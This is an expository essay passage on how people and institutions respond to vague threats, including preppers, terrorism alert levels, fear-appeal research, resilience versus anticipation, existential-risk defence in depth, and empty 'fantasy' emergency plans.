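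Researchers have had trouble repeating these results. In experiments reported in 2018, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tried several ways of reducing people's sense of control and found no increase in illusory patterns. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found little evidence that reducing people's control made them believe more in conspiracies. Researchers including Aaron Kay, one of the theory's founders, ran a replication in the United States and the Netherlands and also did not find that a loss of control strengthened belief in a controlling God.

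The theory could still be true of people who lose their jobs or live through a war, because remembering an uncontrollable event for a few minutes may not make students feel helpless enough. But if the memory task is too weak, the original experiments shouldn't have worked either.

Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild applied the theory to enemies in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010). They found that when people who generally felt little control over their lives were reminded of outside hazards, they attributed more influence to a personal enemy. In another study, threatening people's control over hazards strengthened their belief that a political enemy was conspiring. But when people's control was under threat, thinking about an enemy with ambiguous power made the world seem less risky and them feel more in control.

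This is close to what Kinnvall and Mitzen describe in the politics of fear, except that here people find an enemy without a politician's help. An enemy is easier to understand than a long list of accidents and diseases. However, these experiments use manipulations similar to ones that have failed to produce illusory patterns, so they need large replications before we can conclude much from them. They also suggest an alternative to general precautions, in which people settle on an enemy as a target, even if it is the wrong one.

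### One precaution and limited attention

If a precaution relieves anxiety, people may stop after the first one. The psychologist Elke Weber called this the single action bias. In a 1997 study of Illinois farmers, she found that those concerned about global warming had usually changed how they grew their crops, changed how they priced them, or supported government action. They hardly ever did more than one of these, although a combination would have protected them better. Weber suggested that the first step relieved their worry, whether or not it was the most effective.

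People can also stop after one precaution for practical reasons. A farmer who has just paid for irrigation has less money for other precautions and less need for them, because a drought will now do less damage. To show a bias, researchers would have to find that people stop when another precaution is still clearly worth its cost, which is hard to establish with a survey of farmers.

Studies of green behaviour provide a partial test because they measure whether people who have done one thing for the environment do less afterwards. In a 2019 meta-analysis of these experiments, Alexander Maki and colleagues found that encouraging one such behaviour slightly increased people's intentions to do others but had almost no effect on what they did. This doesn't support a strong general bias towards stopping after one action. But a person who recycles is not trying to protect their own household, so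 the bias might still apply to people who buy bottled water before a storm.

Weber also popularised the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. Early evidence came from Argentine farmers. When they saw a forecast of a dry season, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risks hadn't changed.

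COVID-19 provided a much larger test. If people had a limited capacity for worry, concern about the climate should have collapsed in 2020. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in 2019 and again in June 2020 and found little sign that it had. In a later paper, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues distinguished worry from attention and found that attention, rather than worry, seems to be limited. As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to the climate, but those who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about the climate.

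### What do preppers think will happen?

Preppers store food, water, medicine and sometimes weapons to survive a disaster without outside help. Many Americans keep supplies for a storm, but preppers plan for longer emergencies and for dangers such as terrorism and war. Estimates of their number in the United States range from three million to 20 million, depending on the definition. Mills (2018), in *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns*, counted 46 survival-themed conventions in the country between March 2014 and May 2015 and noted that chains such as Costco had begun to sell survival food.

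In 2014 Mills interviewed 39 preppers in 18 states, often staying with families for three or four days, looking through their stores and helping with jobs such as butchering livestock. They expected most disasters to be temporary and doubted that they would ever need their supplies, and ten of them compared prepping to insurance. Earlier researchers, some of whom had relied on television documentaries, had portrayed preppers as certain that the apocalypse was coming. Most of the preppers Mills met had enough to last a few months at most, which they kept in garages, in spare bedrooms or under the stairs, and only one couple had a bunker.

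Mills called the preppers' anxiety "objectless" because they weren't preparing for any one disaster. One woman described a general uneasiness, and another said she was getting ready for a change of life, whatever it might be. But when they explained why they prepped, they regularly listed terrorist attacks, foreign wars, infectious disease, damage to the power grid, natural disasters and economic collapse. Unprompted, 32 of the 39 brought up Ebola and ISIS, the two biggest disaster stories in the news at the time.

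People with a list like that have threats in mind, even if they don't know which will happen or whether any will, so theirs isn't anxiety without an object in Giddens's sense. The same is true of the "intense, but vague anxiety" described in The Conversation's *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster*, which names possible causes including climate change, financial collapse and malevolent machine intelligence. The preppers' concerns aren't unusual. Mills cites a 2017 Chapman University survey in which 48% of Americans said they were afraid of international conflict, 44% of economic collapse and 36% of a collapse of the electrical grid.

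Preppers' precautions are general because very different disasters would cause some of the same problems. A flood, a cyberattack or a pandemic could each empty the shops, cut off the power and prevent help from arriving, so one stock of supplies can serve for all three. The calculation with ten dangers relies on this reasoning. Mills's preppers reasoned similarly, believing that no single disaster was very likely but that the combined risk was too large to ignore.

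The preppers Mills interviewed may have been uneasy first and picked up their list of threats afterwards. The dangers they mentioned followed the headlines, which could mean that generally anxious people kept finding new things to worry about, or that people learned about new dangers from the news. Mills recruited through prepping websites, where newcomers can pick up a standard set of threats, and an interview years after someone began prepping can't easily establish whether the unease or the specific fears came first.

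Official advice explains some of their choices without a theory of anxiety. One man became more interested after he learned that FEMA recommends keeping two weeks' worth of water. Another reasoned that if the government told people to prepare, preparing might not be a bad idea. Getting advice from the same agency and goods from the same shops would also explain why so many people store similar things. Giddens's idea of substitutes could not explain that similarity.

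Many of Mills's preppers traced their interest to a concrete event, most often Hurricane Katrina in 2005. One woman said a light came on for her as she watched New Orleans flood. A man said that something on the news every month convinced him that anything could happen anywhere. These accounts fit the security motivation theory, in which a vivid sign of danger triggers alarm. The theory also predicts that each purchase should calm people for a while. The Cold War survivalists who said they weren't worried are consistent with that, but Mills didn't measure anxiety before and after people stocked up. Some may also keep preparing because, as Mills noted, learning to be self-sufficient can be enjoyable whether or not a disaster comes.

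Preppers don't fit the single action bias very well, because they keep adding to their supplies and skills for years. They may be exceptions, though, because people who bought one case of water in 2005 and then stopped wouldn't have answered an appeal on a prepping website. Mills interviewed no comparison group, so his study can't explain why so many other Americans saw the same pictures of New Orleans and bought nothing.

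## What do people do with a warning that names no time, place or target?

Official advice encouraged some of the preppers Mills interviewed. From 2002 to 2011 the US government had a system for warning the whole country about terrorism, but officials who used it often couldn't say who might attack, where or when. People who did nothing about such a warning may have held back because they didn't know what the danger was, or because they didn't know what to do about it.

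### Yellow, orange and duct tape

The Bush administration set up the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. Its five colour-coded levels were green for a low risk of terrorist attack, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The Secretary of Homeland Security consulted other senior officials and chose the national level based on intelligence and how vulnerable the likely targets were.

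The national level never fell below yellow, so for most people a warning meant a move from yellow to orange. People who heard the news learned that officials were more worried than before, but usually not what kind of attack to expect, which city was in danger or when the danger would pass. The colours did not stand for any stated probability. Some later alerts were narrower. In August 2004, for example, the department raised the level only for the financial sector in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington.

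On 7 February 2003 the US government raised the terrorism alert level to orange. Three days later, federal officials advised households to keep three days of food and water, along with duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against a chemical or biological attack. Shoppers in Washington and elsewhere emptied the shelves of hardware stores. By the end of the week Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had asked people not to start sealing their doors and windows.

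The buyers still didn't know where or when an attack might come, although the sheeting suggested what kind it might be. But they now had a list of things to buy, and they bought them. Empty shelves don't show how many people responded, because a shop that normally sells a few dozen rolls of tape a day will run out even if nearly everyone in town stays at home.

### How officials responded to orange

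The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined three orange alerts between March 2003 and January 2004 in *Homeland Security* (2004). Of the 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories it surveyed, 26 agencies and 43 states and territories replied. They generally said they had received neither specific information about the threat nor guidance on what to do, which they believed made it harder to tell whether they were at risk and to choose protective measures. Many had first heard about a change in the alert level from the media.

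Most of the federal agencies already worked at a high level of security, so they mainly did more of the same, such as sending guards on more frequent patrols. States varied more, and said that how much they did depended partly on whether they had specific information about the threat. In testimony three months earlier, GAO had quoted a state official who said that knowing the likely targets would let the state concentrate its response instead of applying general security measures everywhere. This fits the claim that vague threats lead to general precautions and specific threats to targeted ones, at least among officials whose jobs require them to act.

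Agencies and states also told GAO that the extra measures made their employees feel more secure, even though the agencies and states could not have known whether they were protecting the right places. This fits Woody and Szechtman's view that taking a precaution calms people even when its details make little difference.

GAO recommended that the department follow the advice of risk communication experts, who say that a warning should come promptly, through several channels, and with specific information about the threat and what to do. The department generally agreed. However, officials can't name a target they don't know, and may have good reasons not to name one if doing so would expose an informant. They are freer to give useful instructions. GAO's respondents complained about the lack of both threat details and instructions, so their answers don't show which would have helped them more.

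Janet Napolitano, a later Secretary of Homeland Security, said that the colours often gave the public "little practical information". In April 2011 her department replaced them with the National Terrorism Advisory System, whose alerts were to cover a specific threat and have an end date. An end date addresses the problem Szechtman and Woody described in animals, that a possible danger gives no sign of when it has passed. In December 2015, less than five years later, the department added bulletins so that it could again warn of a general danger when it had no particular plot to report.

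### What makes people act on a disaster warning?

In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warning systems and how people respond to them. They concluded that the nature and content of a warning strongly affect whether people heed it. It matters who sends the warning and by what channel, how often people hear it, and whether it is consistent, credible, accurate and easy to understand. Emergency planning advice based on their review adds that people respond more when a message is more specific about the hazard, the location at risk and what to do.

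Mileti and Sorensen described how people respond to a warning. They have to hear it, understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them before they choose what to do. They also look for confirmation, such as by calling a neighbour. An orange alert for the entire United States was likely to cause trouble when people had to decide whether it applied to them. A resident of rural Montana could understand and believe the alert but have no reason to think that terrorists would come there.

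A specific warning is also useful to people outside the danger area. Mileti and Sorensen pointed out that in most emergencies, most people who can hear a warning are safe. If a flood warning names the streets by the river, families on the hill can stay where they are. But nobody could learn from a national orange alert that they were safe.

Mileti and Sorensen listed the "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings, among the myths that field studies contradict, along with the belief that warnings cause panic. The finding about false alarms may not apply to a warning like an orange alert. The studies they reviewed were mostly about dangers such as floods and hurricanes, where people can usually see afterwards that the storm was real but turned away. After an orange alert the public had no such evidence, because the officials who raised the level also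 decided when to lower it, and nothing visible happened in between.

The timing of a danger also affects which precautions make sense. Mileti and Sorensen gave the example of earthquakes. A household might buy insurance if scientists say its region is likely to have an earthquake sometime over a long period, whereas a credible short-term prediction could justify leaving.

Warnings about real disasters usually give these details together. Forecasters who know where a hurricane will land usually also know when, and can tell people which roads to take. As a result, most studies can't show which detail made people act.

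### Does it help to talk about actions instead of risk?

Mileti later worked on a telephone survey of 3,300 American households, carried out between April 2007 and February 2008, when the colour-coded system was still in use. The response rate was 35%, and the analysis used the 2,772 people who answered all the relevant questions. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012) reported the survey in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* and argued that campaigns should spend less time on how great the danger is and more on what people can do about it.

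Interviewers asked about four precautions: making an emergency plan, storing supplies such as food and water, buying things such as gas masks or duct tape, and copying important documents. On average, people had taken 1.2 of the four. The count included precautions taken for any reason, so storing water for hurricanes counted the same as storing it for fear of terrorism. The interviews also can't show what people did on the days when the alert level rose.

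Wood and colleagues asked people how many of the four precautions they had received information about and how many they had seen acquaintances take. They also asked how much people knew about preparing for terrorism, how effective they thought the precautions were, and whether they had looked for information or discussed it. The researchers then estimated how strongly each factor was linked to taking precautions, holding the others constant. In the list below, a coefficient of 0.33 means that a rise of one standard deviation in a factor went with a rise of 0.33 in precautions taken, also measured in standard deviations.

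- Knowing people who had taken precautions: 0.33
- Believing that the precautions work: 0.18
- Having received information about the precautions: 0.17
- Knowing about preparation: 0.14
- Looking for information and discussing it: 0.09

Together, the factors in the model accounted for 38% of the variation in how many precautions people took. For each additional precaution, out of four, that people had seen their acquaintances take, they had on average taken about a third of a precaution more themselves.

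Wood and colleagues suggested that people partly infer from their neighbours' precautions that the precautions work. This inference seems to explain little of the link between seeing precautions and taking them. The coefficient was 0.18 from seeing precautions to believing in them and 0.18 from believing in them to taking them, so the path through belief contributes only about 0.03 (0.18 × 0.18). People may copy their friends for other reasons, or have friends who are like them. People who already keep a stocked cellar are also more likely to notice other people's cellars and remember advice about them.

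The survey supports the idea that practical information helps, but it doesn't show that practical information matters more than information about the danger, because the model didn't include how great people thought the risk was or what they had been told about it. Wood and colleagues left risk perception to future research. They cite earlier work on earthquakes that gives their view some support. In that work, household precautions were more closely related to how effective people thought the precautions were than to how great they thought the risk was.

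They also noted that experiencing a disaster may be the strongest motive to prepare, but that people typically feel as safe as before within about two years. Giddens's driver forgets a crash much sooner than that.

### Threat and efficacy

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes fail. She built on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's idea that people can respond to a warning by controlling either the danger or their fear.

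According to the model, people first judge how bad a threat would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they think no more about it. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything about it. This depends on whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they are capable of doing it (self-efficacy). In February 2003, a worried parent in Washington might have asked whether plastic sheeting keeps out nerve gas, and then whether she could seal a room before the gas arrived.

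If she answered yes to both, the model predicts that she would act to control the danger. If she thought the sheeting was useless, she would try to control her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the news, telling herself that an attack won't happen, or deciding that the government is exaggerating. On this view, a message that warns of a threat without offering a believable remedy can make people less willing to protect themselves than if they had never heard it.

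The avoidance looks much like Giddens's pragmatic acceptance, which he attributed to anxiety without an object. In Witte's model, however, people may know exactly what they fear and avoid thinking about it because they feel powerless. The model also differs from Fiske's account of nuclear war, in which people who feel powerless may simply be calm and realistic.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

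*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on frightening messages, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The studies measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

On average, the frightening messages moved people modestly towards the recommendation, by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If responses follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who saw the frightening message scored above the comparison group's average, where 50% would mean no effect.

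To test the role of efficacy, Tannenbaum and colleagues separated messages that assured people they could take the recommended action, or that it would work, from messages that did not:

| | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |

Frightening messages had about twice as large an effect when they included an efficacy statement, as the extended parallel process model predicts. But messages without one still had a positive effect on average, which contradicts the stronger prediction that they backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average, although some individual samples had negative results. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, more frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately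 frightening ones.

This is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because leaving out an efficacy statement doesn't make people feel helpless. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung already knows that quitting is possible and would help. Researchers measured whether people felt afraid in only 71 of the samples, so the studies also provide little evidence about whether those who ignored a message were controlling their fear or had not felt afraid.

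Studies that varied efficacy within one experiment provide a better test. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, with more than 230 people at each level of efficacy, the effect of fear was 0.36 when efficacy was low, 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large one when it was high (0.81). But in an experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, with 40 women in each comparison, the threat had its largest effect when the message contained no efficacy statement.

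The meta-analysis also separated the severity of a harm from people's susceptibility to it. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, while messages that also stressed people's own risk did change behaviour. A breast cancer leaflet, for instance, might give the number of women who develop the disease and add that the reader runs that risk too. The writer of a national terrorism alert can't honestly make the danger personal in this way without knowing who the targets are.

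People responded more to requests for a single act, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than to requests for repeated acts, such as exercising (0.21). This differs from Weber's single action bias, in which people stop after taking one precaution. The finding may help explain why buying duct tape appealed to people more than months of watchfulness would have.

### Vague threat or vague remedy?

A warning may be vague about the danger, about what people should do, or about both. The gas leak and the terrorism alerts provide an example of each combination:

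| | People know something that would help | People don't know of anything that would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific threat** | Smelling gas in the kitchen | Smelling gas in a stuck lift |
| **Vague threat** | An orange alert with advice to store food and buy duct tape | An orange alert on its own |

Adding advice to an orange alert should lead more people to act if they hold back because they don't know what they can do about the threat, but it should make little difference if they hold back because the threat is vague.

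On the whole, the evidence favours the explanation that ordinary people do nothing because they have no remedy. In February 2003, some people acted on a vague threat once officials told them what to buy. In the survey by Wood and colleagues, people who had received practical information took more precautions, as did people who believed that the precautions work. Messages about specific dangers had a stronger effect when they included efficacy statements. Cold War activists and survivalists differed from the public mainly in what they thought they could achieve.

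However, in the meta-analysis, messages with several non-specific recommendations, such as general advice to eat better and exercise more, had an average effect of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for messages with a single specific recommendation. The difference is well within the margin of error. A remedy may therefore not need to be precise, as long as people know roughly how to carry it out. But the comparison is between different studies, which also differed in their topics and audiences.

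The vagueness of the threat still matters, most clearly for officials who have to decide where to send the police. It can also discourage people from acting, for a reason unrelated to anxiety. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack on one of 50 equally likely cities, so each city faces a 0.2% chance. If the government learns that the target is Denver, Denver's risk rises to 10%, which is 50 times as high. A Denver resident who ignored the general warning but left town after the specific one may simply have been responding to the difference in the odds.

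None of these studies separately varied how specific the threat and the precaution were. GAO's respondents lacked information on both, the household survey didn't measure the perceived threat, and the meta-analysis was mostly about known dangers such as smoking, HIV and drink-driving. An experiment could randomly assign each household one of four warnings, with or without a named kind of attack and with or without a specific precaution. All four would give the same probability of an attack on the household's own city, so that naming the kind of attack didn't also make it seem more likely. The researchers could then offer everyone a free emergency kit and a place at a meeting about the city's defences, and count how many people accepted either. If including a specific precaution increased take-up equally whether or not the warning named the attack, and naming the attack made no difference,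 the vagueness of the threat would not be what stops people from acting.

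## When is a general precaution the right one?

Storing food for an unknown disaster may be a good decision or may only calm a household's nerves, depending on how much the food would help and what else the money could have bought. Governments face the same choice with much larger sums. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that they should usually spend less on predicting disasters and more on being able to recover from them.

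### Anticipation and resilience

"Anticipation Versus Resilience", a chapter of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), describes two ways of handling danger. In anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent a harm, for example by banning a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with an unexpected harm after it appears and to learn from it. Wildavsky's example of resilience is a drug industry inventive enough to produce treatments for new diseases.

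He thought resilience was usually better than prevention, because prevention requires officials to know what will happen, when, how and on what scale, and then to act on that knowledge. With a diffuse threat, much of that information is missing.

Wildavsky (1979) had already argued that too much prevention could be dangerous. His letter to a magazine, *Trial Without Error*, was dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote that possible harms are endless compared with those that have happened. Guarding against all of them would cost so much that small firms couldn't compete, and the large organisations that remained would all tend to respond to trouble in the same way. When a surprise came, society would already have spent the money it needed to recover, and its one standard response would probably be wrong.

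He proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they came. For energy, this meant using several sources so that the failure of one wouldn't be ruinous. He defended nuclear power in the letter, but said he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the industry. He also accepted that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond.

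In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) suggested that anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, while a general ability to handle emergencies may be better value for unfamiliar ones. This leaves out dangers that are both familiar and catastrophic, such as nuclear war. Wildavsky also claimed that richer societies are safer. Katzman agreed that this was true on average, but pointed out that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada.

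Wildavsky's distinction differs slightly from the one between general and targeted precautions. Rules that make every laboratory report its accidents are general, but their purpose is prevention. A stock of smallpox vaccine is targeted, although doctors would use most of it only after an outbreak began. His argument about ignorance applies to any measure that depends on guessing the right danger, whether people use it before or after the disaster.

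### Ten unknown paths

Suppose a catastrophe could happen in ten ways, each with a 1% chance, and at most one of them will happen, so the total risk is 10%. A government can afford only one of two equally expensive measures. The targeted measure cuts the risk from one of the ten by 90%, and the general measure cuts the risk from each of the ten by 20%.

The targeted measure removes 0.9 percentage points of risk (90% of 1), while the general one removes 2 (20% of 10). The general measure therefore reduces risk more than twice as much, even though it does much less about any particular danger. Nesse's smoke-detector calculation is about whether a precaution is worth its cost, whereas here the costs are equal and only the reduction in risk matters.

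The result changes if one path is much more dangerous than the others:

| Share of the total risk on the worst path | Removed by the targeted measure | Removed by the general measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (all paths equal) | 0.9 points | 2 points |
| 22% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 4.5 points | 2 points |

The targeted measure wins when:

0.9 × share of the risk on that path > 0.2

This means a share of more than about 22% (0.2 ÷ 0.9). If a government knows that one path accounts for more than that share of the danger, it can concentrate on that path without being certain which disaster is coming.

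The comparison depends heavily on the 20% figure, which is the hardest number to estimate. With ten equal paths, a general measure has to remove more than 9% of the risk from each to beat the targeted one. If it removes only 5%, the targeted measure is better, even when nobody has any idea which path is dangerous.

### What is it worth to find out?

Suppose instead that one path carries the whole 10% risk and the other nine are harmless, but nobody knows which is which. A targeted measure against a guessed path has a one in ten chance of removing 9 percentage points, so on average it still removes 0.9. The general measure still removes 2. If researchers could identify the dangerous path, the targeted measure would remove 9 points. The discovery would therefore remove 7 points more than the general measure does, a far larger gain than the 2 points from the general measure.

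Research isn't certain to succeed, and it uses money that could have gone on protection. Suppose the government can afford two purchases and that research costs the same as either measure. It could buy two different general measures, each of which removes 20% of whatever risk is left, for a total of 3.6 points. Or it could pay for research first, then buy the targeted measure if the research succeeds and a general one if it fails. If *p* is the chance of success, the second plan removes on average:

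9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p* points

This is more than 3.6 when *p* is above about 23%. The research can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed, but it has to finish before the catastrophe.

If the ten paths are equally dangerous, finding that out doesn't help, because the government would buy general measures anyway. Research is useful when most of the danger comes from a few sources and people can act once they identify them. Asteroid surveys meet both conditions, since a few objects account for most of the danger and NASA has shown that it can change an asteroid's orbit.

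For this reason, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) recommends regular scanning for unknown risks. It adds that organisations must make sure warnings reach decision-makers. In the calculation, a discovery has no value if decision-makers never hear about it.

### When nobody is left to recover

Wildavsky's case relies on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in *Existential Risks* (2002) that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable" for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because there may be nobody left to learn. He concluded that people must foresee such dangers and be willing to pay for decisive action before they occur.

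This is a serious problem for resilience, and foresight only partly solves it. Bostrom's own list of ways humanity could suddenly go extinct includes "something unforeseen", because he thought it would be foolish to assume that people had already imagined every major risk. People can't take decisive action against a particular danger they haven't imagined.

Some general measures can still help by preventing disasters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that general safety norms that prevent known kinds of accident also reduce risks nobody has yet seen. Keeping dangerous information away from malicious groups may likewise prevent many different attacks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also think people who create catastrophic risks will be more careful if others can hold them responsible, though this can tempt them to hide the danger instead.

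Some catastrophes would also begin on a scale that people could survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three stages at which people can stop an extinction: preventing the catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it in large enough numbers to rebuild. The chance of extinction is then:

chance that prevention fails × chance that the response fails × chance that survival fails

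Suppose three successive defences against extinction have a 10%, 50% and 2% chance of failing, where each chance assumes that the previous defences have already failed. The chance of extinction is then 0.1%. *Defense in depth* explains that halving any one of the three chances halves the total, so the 2% is as good a target as the 50% if halving each costs the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest in all three defences.

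How well this answers Bostrom depends on how quickly the harm occurs. A pandemic grows through many rounds of infection, so doctors have time to notice it and respond, but a large enough asteroid does enormous damage at once. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it couldn't have, but if they had been right, nobody would have survived to learn from the mistake.

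For dangers that do get through, Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people living in them at all times. This general measure is based on the barriers engineers use to contain accidents. He argued that ordinary risk analysis fails for extinction events that nobody foresees because it starts from a fixed list of outcomes, whereas a refuge could protect its occupants from a wide range of known and unknown ones. A refuge would do nothing for the billions of people outside, so a government that cared mainly about its present citizens would have much less reason to build one.

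Some general measures are far more drastic. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* includes bunkers and giving up a technology among them. Giving up a technology could prevent accidents that nobody has imagined, but it would also mean losing whatever benefits the technology would have brought. Wildavsky's warning about the downsides of safety measures applies much more strongly to that than to storing a few tins of soup.

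### One plan for many emergencies

Governments already use a version of this reasoning in all-hazards planning. As a general precaution, an emergency agency writes one plan for the tasks that many disasters have in common, such as warning people, moving them, sheltering them and treating the injured. It then adds targeted precautions for particular dangers, since a flood and a chemical leak may require people to go in different directions.

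A shared plan works only to the extent that the disasters it covers are alike. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied what happens when they aren't. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) describes how electrical utilities prepared for nuclear accidents using plans that had worked for natural disasters. Utilities often deal with storms but hardly ever with a reactor accident.

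Moving hundreds of thousands of people off crowded Long Island after a nuclear accident would take a long time even if everyone cooperated. The evacuation would also depend on emergency workers staying at their posts when they might prefer to rescue their own families. A county that has successfully evacuated people before a storm has some useful experience, but it can't assume the same buses and drivers will turn up when there is radiation.

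### Disease X and COVID-19

WHO's planning for Disease X is narrower than all-hazards planning because it covers only infectious disease. Healio's *WHO prioritizes 'Disease X' in R&D blueprint* (2018) reproduces WHO's statement that its research plan would prepare for an unknown pathogen "as far as possible". That limit is sensible because, although scientists can develop ways of making vaccines quickly before they know which virus they will face, they can't test whether a vaccine works against a virus nobody has found.

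Less than two years later, COVID-19 became the first disease to meet the description, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised a vaccine that December. The vaccine used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making part of a virus, so its developers could adapt an existing technique once they had the genome. WHO had asked for this sort of cross-cutting research.

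General research was only part of the reason the vaccines came quickly. Scientists had also studied other coronaviruses, especially the one that causes MERS, and had learned to hold the spike protein in the shape that produces a good immune response. MERS was a named disease on WHO's list. The speed of the vaccines therefore supports combining a flexible method with work on families of viruses. It is weaker evidence for the Disease X label, because much of the research was under way before WHO introduced the label in 2018.

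Countries' wider preparations look less successful. The Global Health Security Index, a ranking of 195 countries published in October 2019, put the United States first and Britain second for their ability to handle an outbreak. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per head than South Korea, which ranked ninth. South Korea had a MERS outbreak in 2015 and had since made it easier to approve new tests in an emergency. Wildavsky would have seen this as learning from a survivable mistake. The comparison shows that a high score for preparedness was a poor guide to what a government would do, but because the three countries differed in many other ways, it can't show how much South Korea's lesson from MERS mattered.

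### Plans that nobody could carry out

Clarke gave the name "fantasy documents" to plans that promise far more than an organisation can deliver. He began studying them after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Clarke, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, describes how the oil industry had planned for a spill there. Of 4,000 barrels, it expected the following:

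- 400 barrels would evaporate or weather away.
- Skimmers would collect 1,000.
- Another 1,000 would disperse.
- The remaining 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500 of them.

Skimmers and shoreline crews would thus recover 2,500 barrels, or about 63% of the oil. Clarke would call a response successful if it recovered 20%, and he wrote that nobody had ever managed this on open water. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed waters and applied them to big ones with little change, so none of their exact figures came from experience with a large spill.

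Clarke describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which specified who would replace officials who died and what transport would be available. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

Clarke thought that such documents serve as symbols that persuade the public, and sometimes the organisation itself, that experts have the problem under control. Guillén writes that Clarke traced them to conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups, all of which may want to see a plan, so they don't require a conspiracy at the top. A regulator who demands a plan will probably get one, whether or not anyone knows how to carry it out.

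Guillén found Clarke undecided about whether fantasy documents do harm. At some points Clarke seems to argue that organisations write the plan and then carry on as before. Elsewhere he says that believing in the plan makes them less vigilant and less likely to learn. Guillén suspected that this second claim was right but wanted better evidence. Either way, an official document that exists to reassure people can resemble Giddens's protective cocoon.

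Clarke also reviewed several disasters in which realistic plans had reduced the damage, so his argument is not against planning. He thinks people should consider the worst that could happen. He blamed the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico partly on experts who had failed to consider a blowout like the one in 1979, which poured oil into the same gulf for nearly ten months.

### Protection from blame

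An organisation may also take precautions mainly to protect itself. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, distinguished primary from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation because of those errors. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) argued that organisations were putting more and more of their effort into managing secondary risk.

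Power gave an example from his own profession. Over the years, academics had written blander university references to protect themselves. Each of them behaved reasonably, but employers learned so little from the references that they hired consultants to check on applicants. He thought that something similar happened when organisations created detailed controls and records to show that they had followed the rules, which left their staff less time to think about the original danger.

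A manager can easily protect herself from blame when the danger is vague. If she prepares for a flood and the water comes over the wall, everyone can see that the wall was too low. But if she prepares for "unforeseen events", nobody can say beforehand what the preparation should achieve, and afterwards she can show a file as evidence that she took the matter seriously.

Power's evidence is weaker than his argument. He began by looking through twenty years of his old accountancy magazines, and he called his observations impressionistic. A precaution taken for selfish reasons can also still be useful. If a hospital buys a generator because its directors fear a lawsuit, it will still have lights in a power cut if the generator works, and the directors' motive is a reason to check that it does.

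He wanted organisations to challenge their own controls and use scenarios to imagine alternatives, not to predict the future. He also wanted the public to accept that a reasonable judgement may turn out to be wrong. Without that acceptance, an official takes a personal risk by admitting that a plan might fail, but not by signing a fantasy document.

### How to recognise an empty precaution

Wildavsky's case for resilience, the calculation and the sceptics' examples suggest some questions to ask about any general precaution:

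1. **What would it do?** Its supporters should be able to name a consequence that several different dangers share, such as a long power cut, and explain how the measure would reduce it.
2. **Has anyone tried it at a similar scale?** A drill or a smaller emergency counts only if it could have revealed a failure. The Alaskan planners' experience with small spills did not tell them whether they could clean up a large one.
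3. **Would the money do more elsewhere?** If one known path carries a large share of the danger, a targeted measure may be better, and if researchers have a fair chance of finding such a path, they may deserve the money first.
4. **What happens to vigilance?** A precaution can do harm if people stop looking for the specific danger once it is in place.
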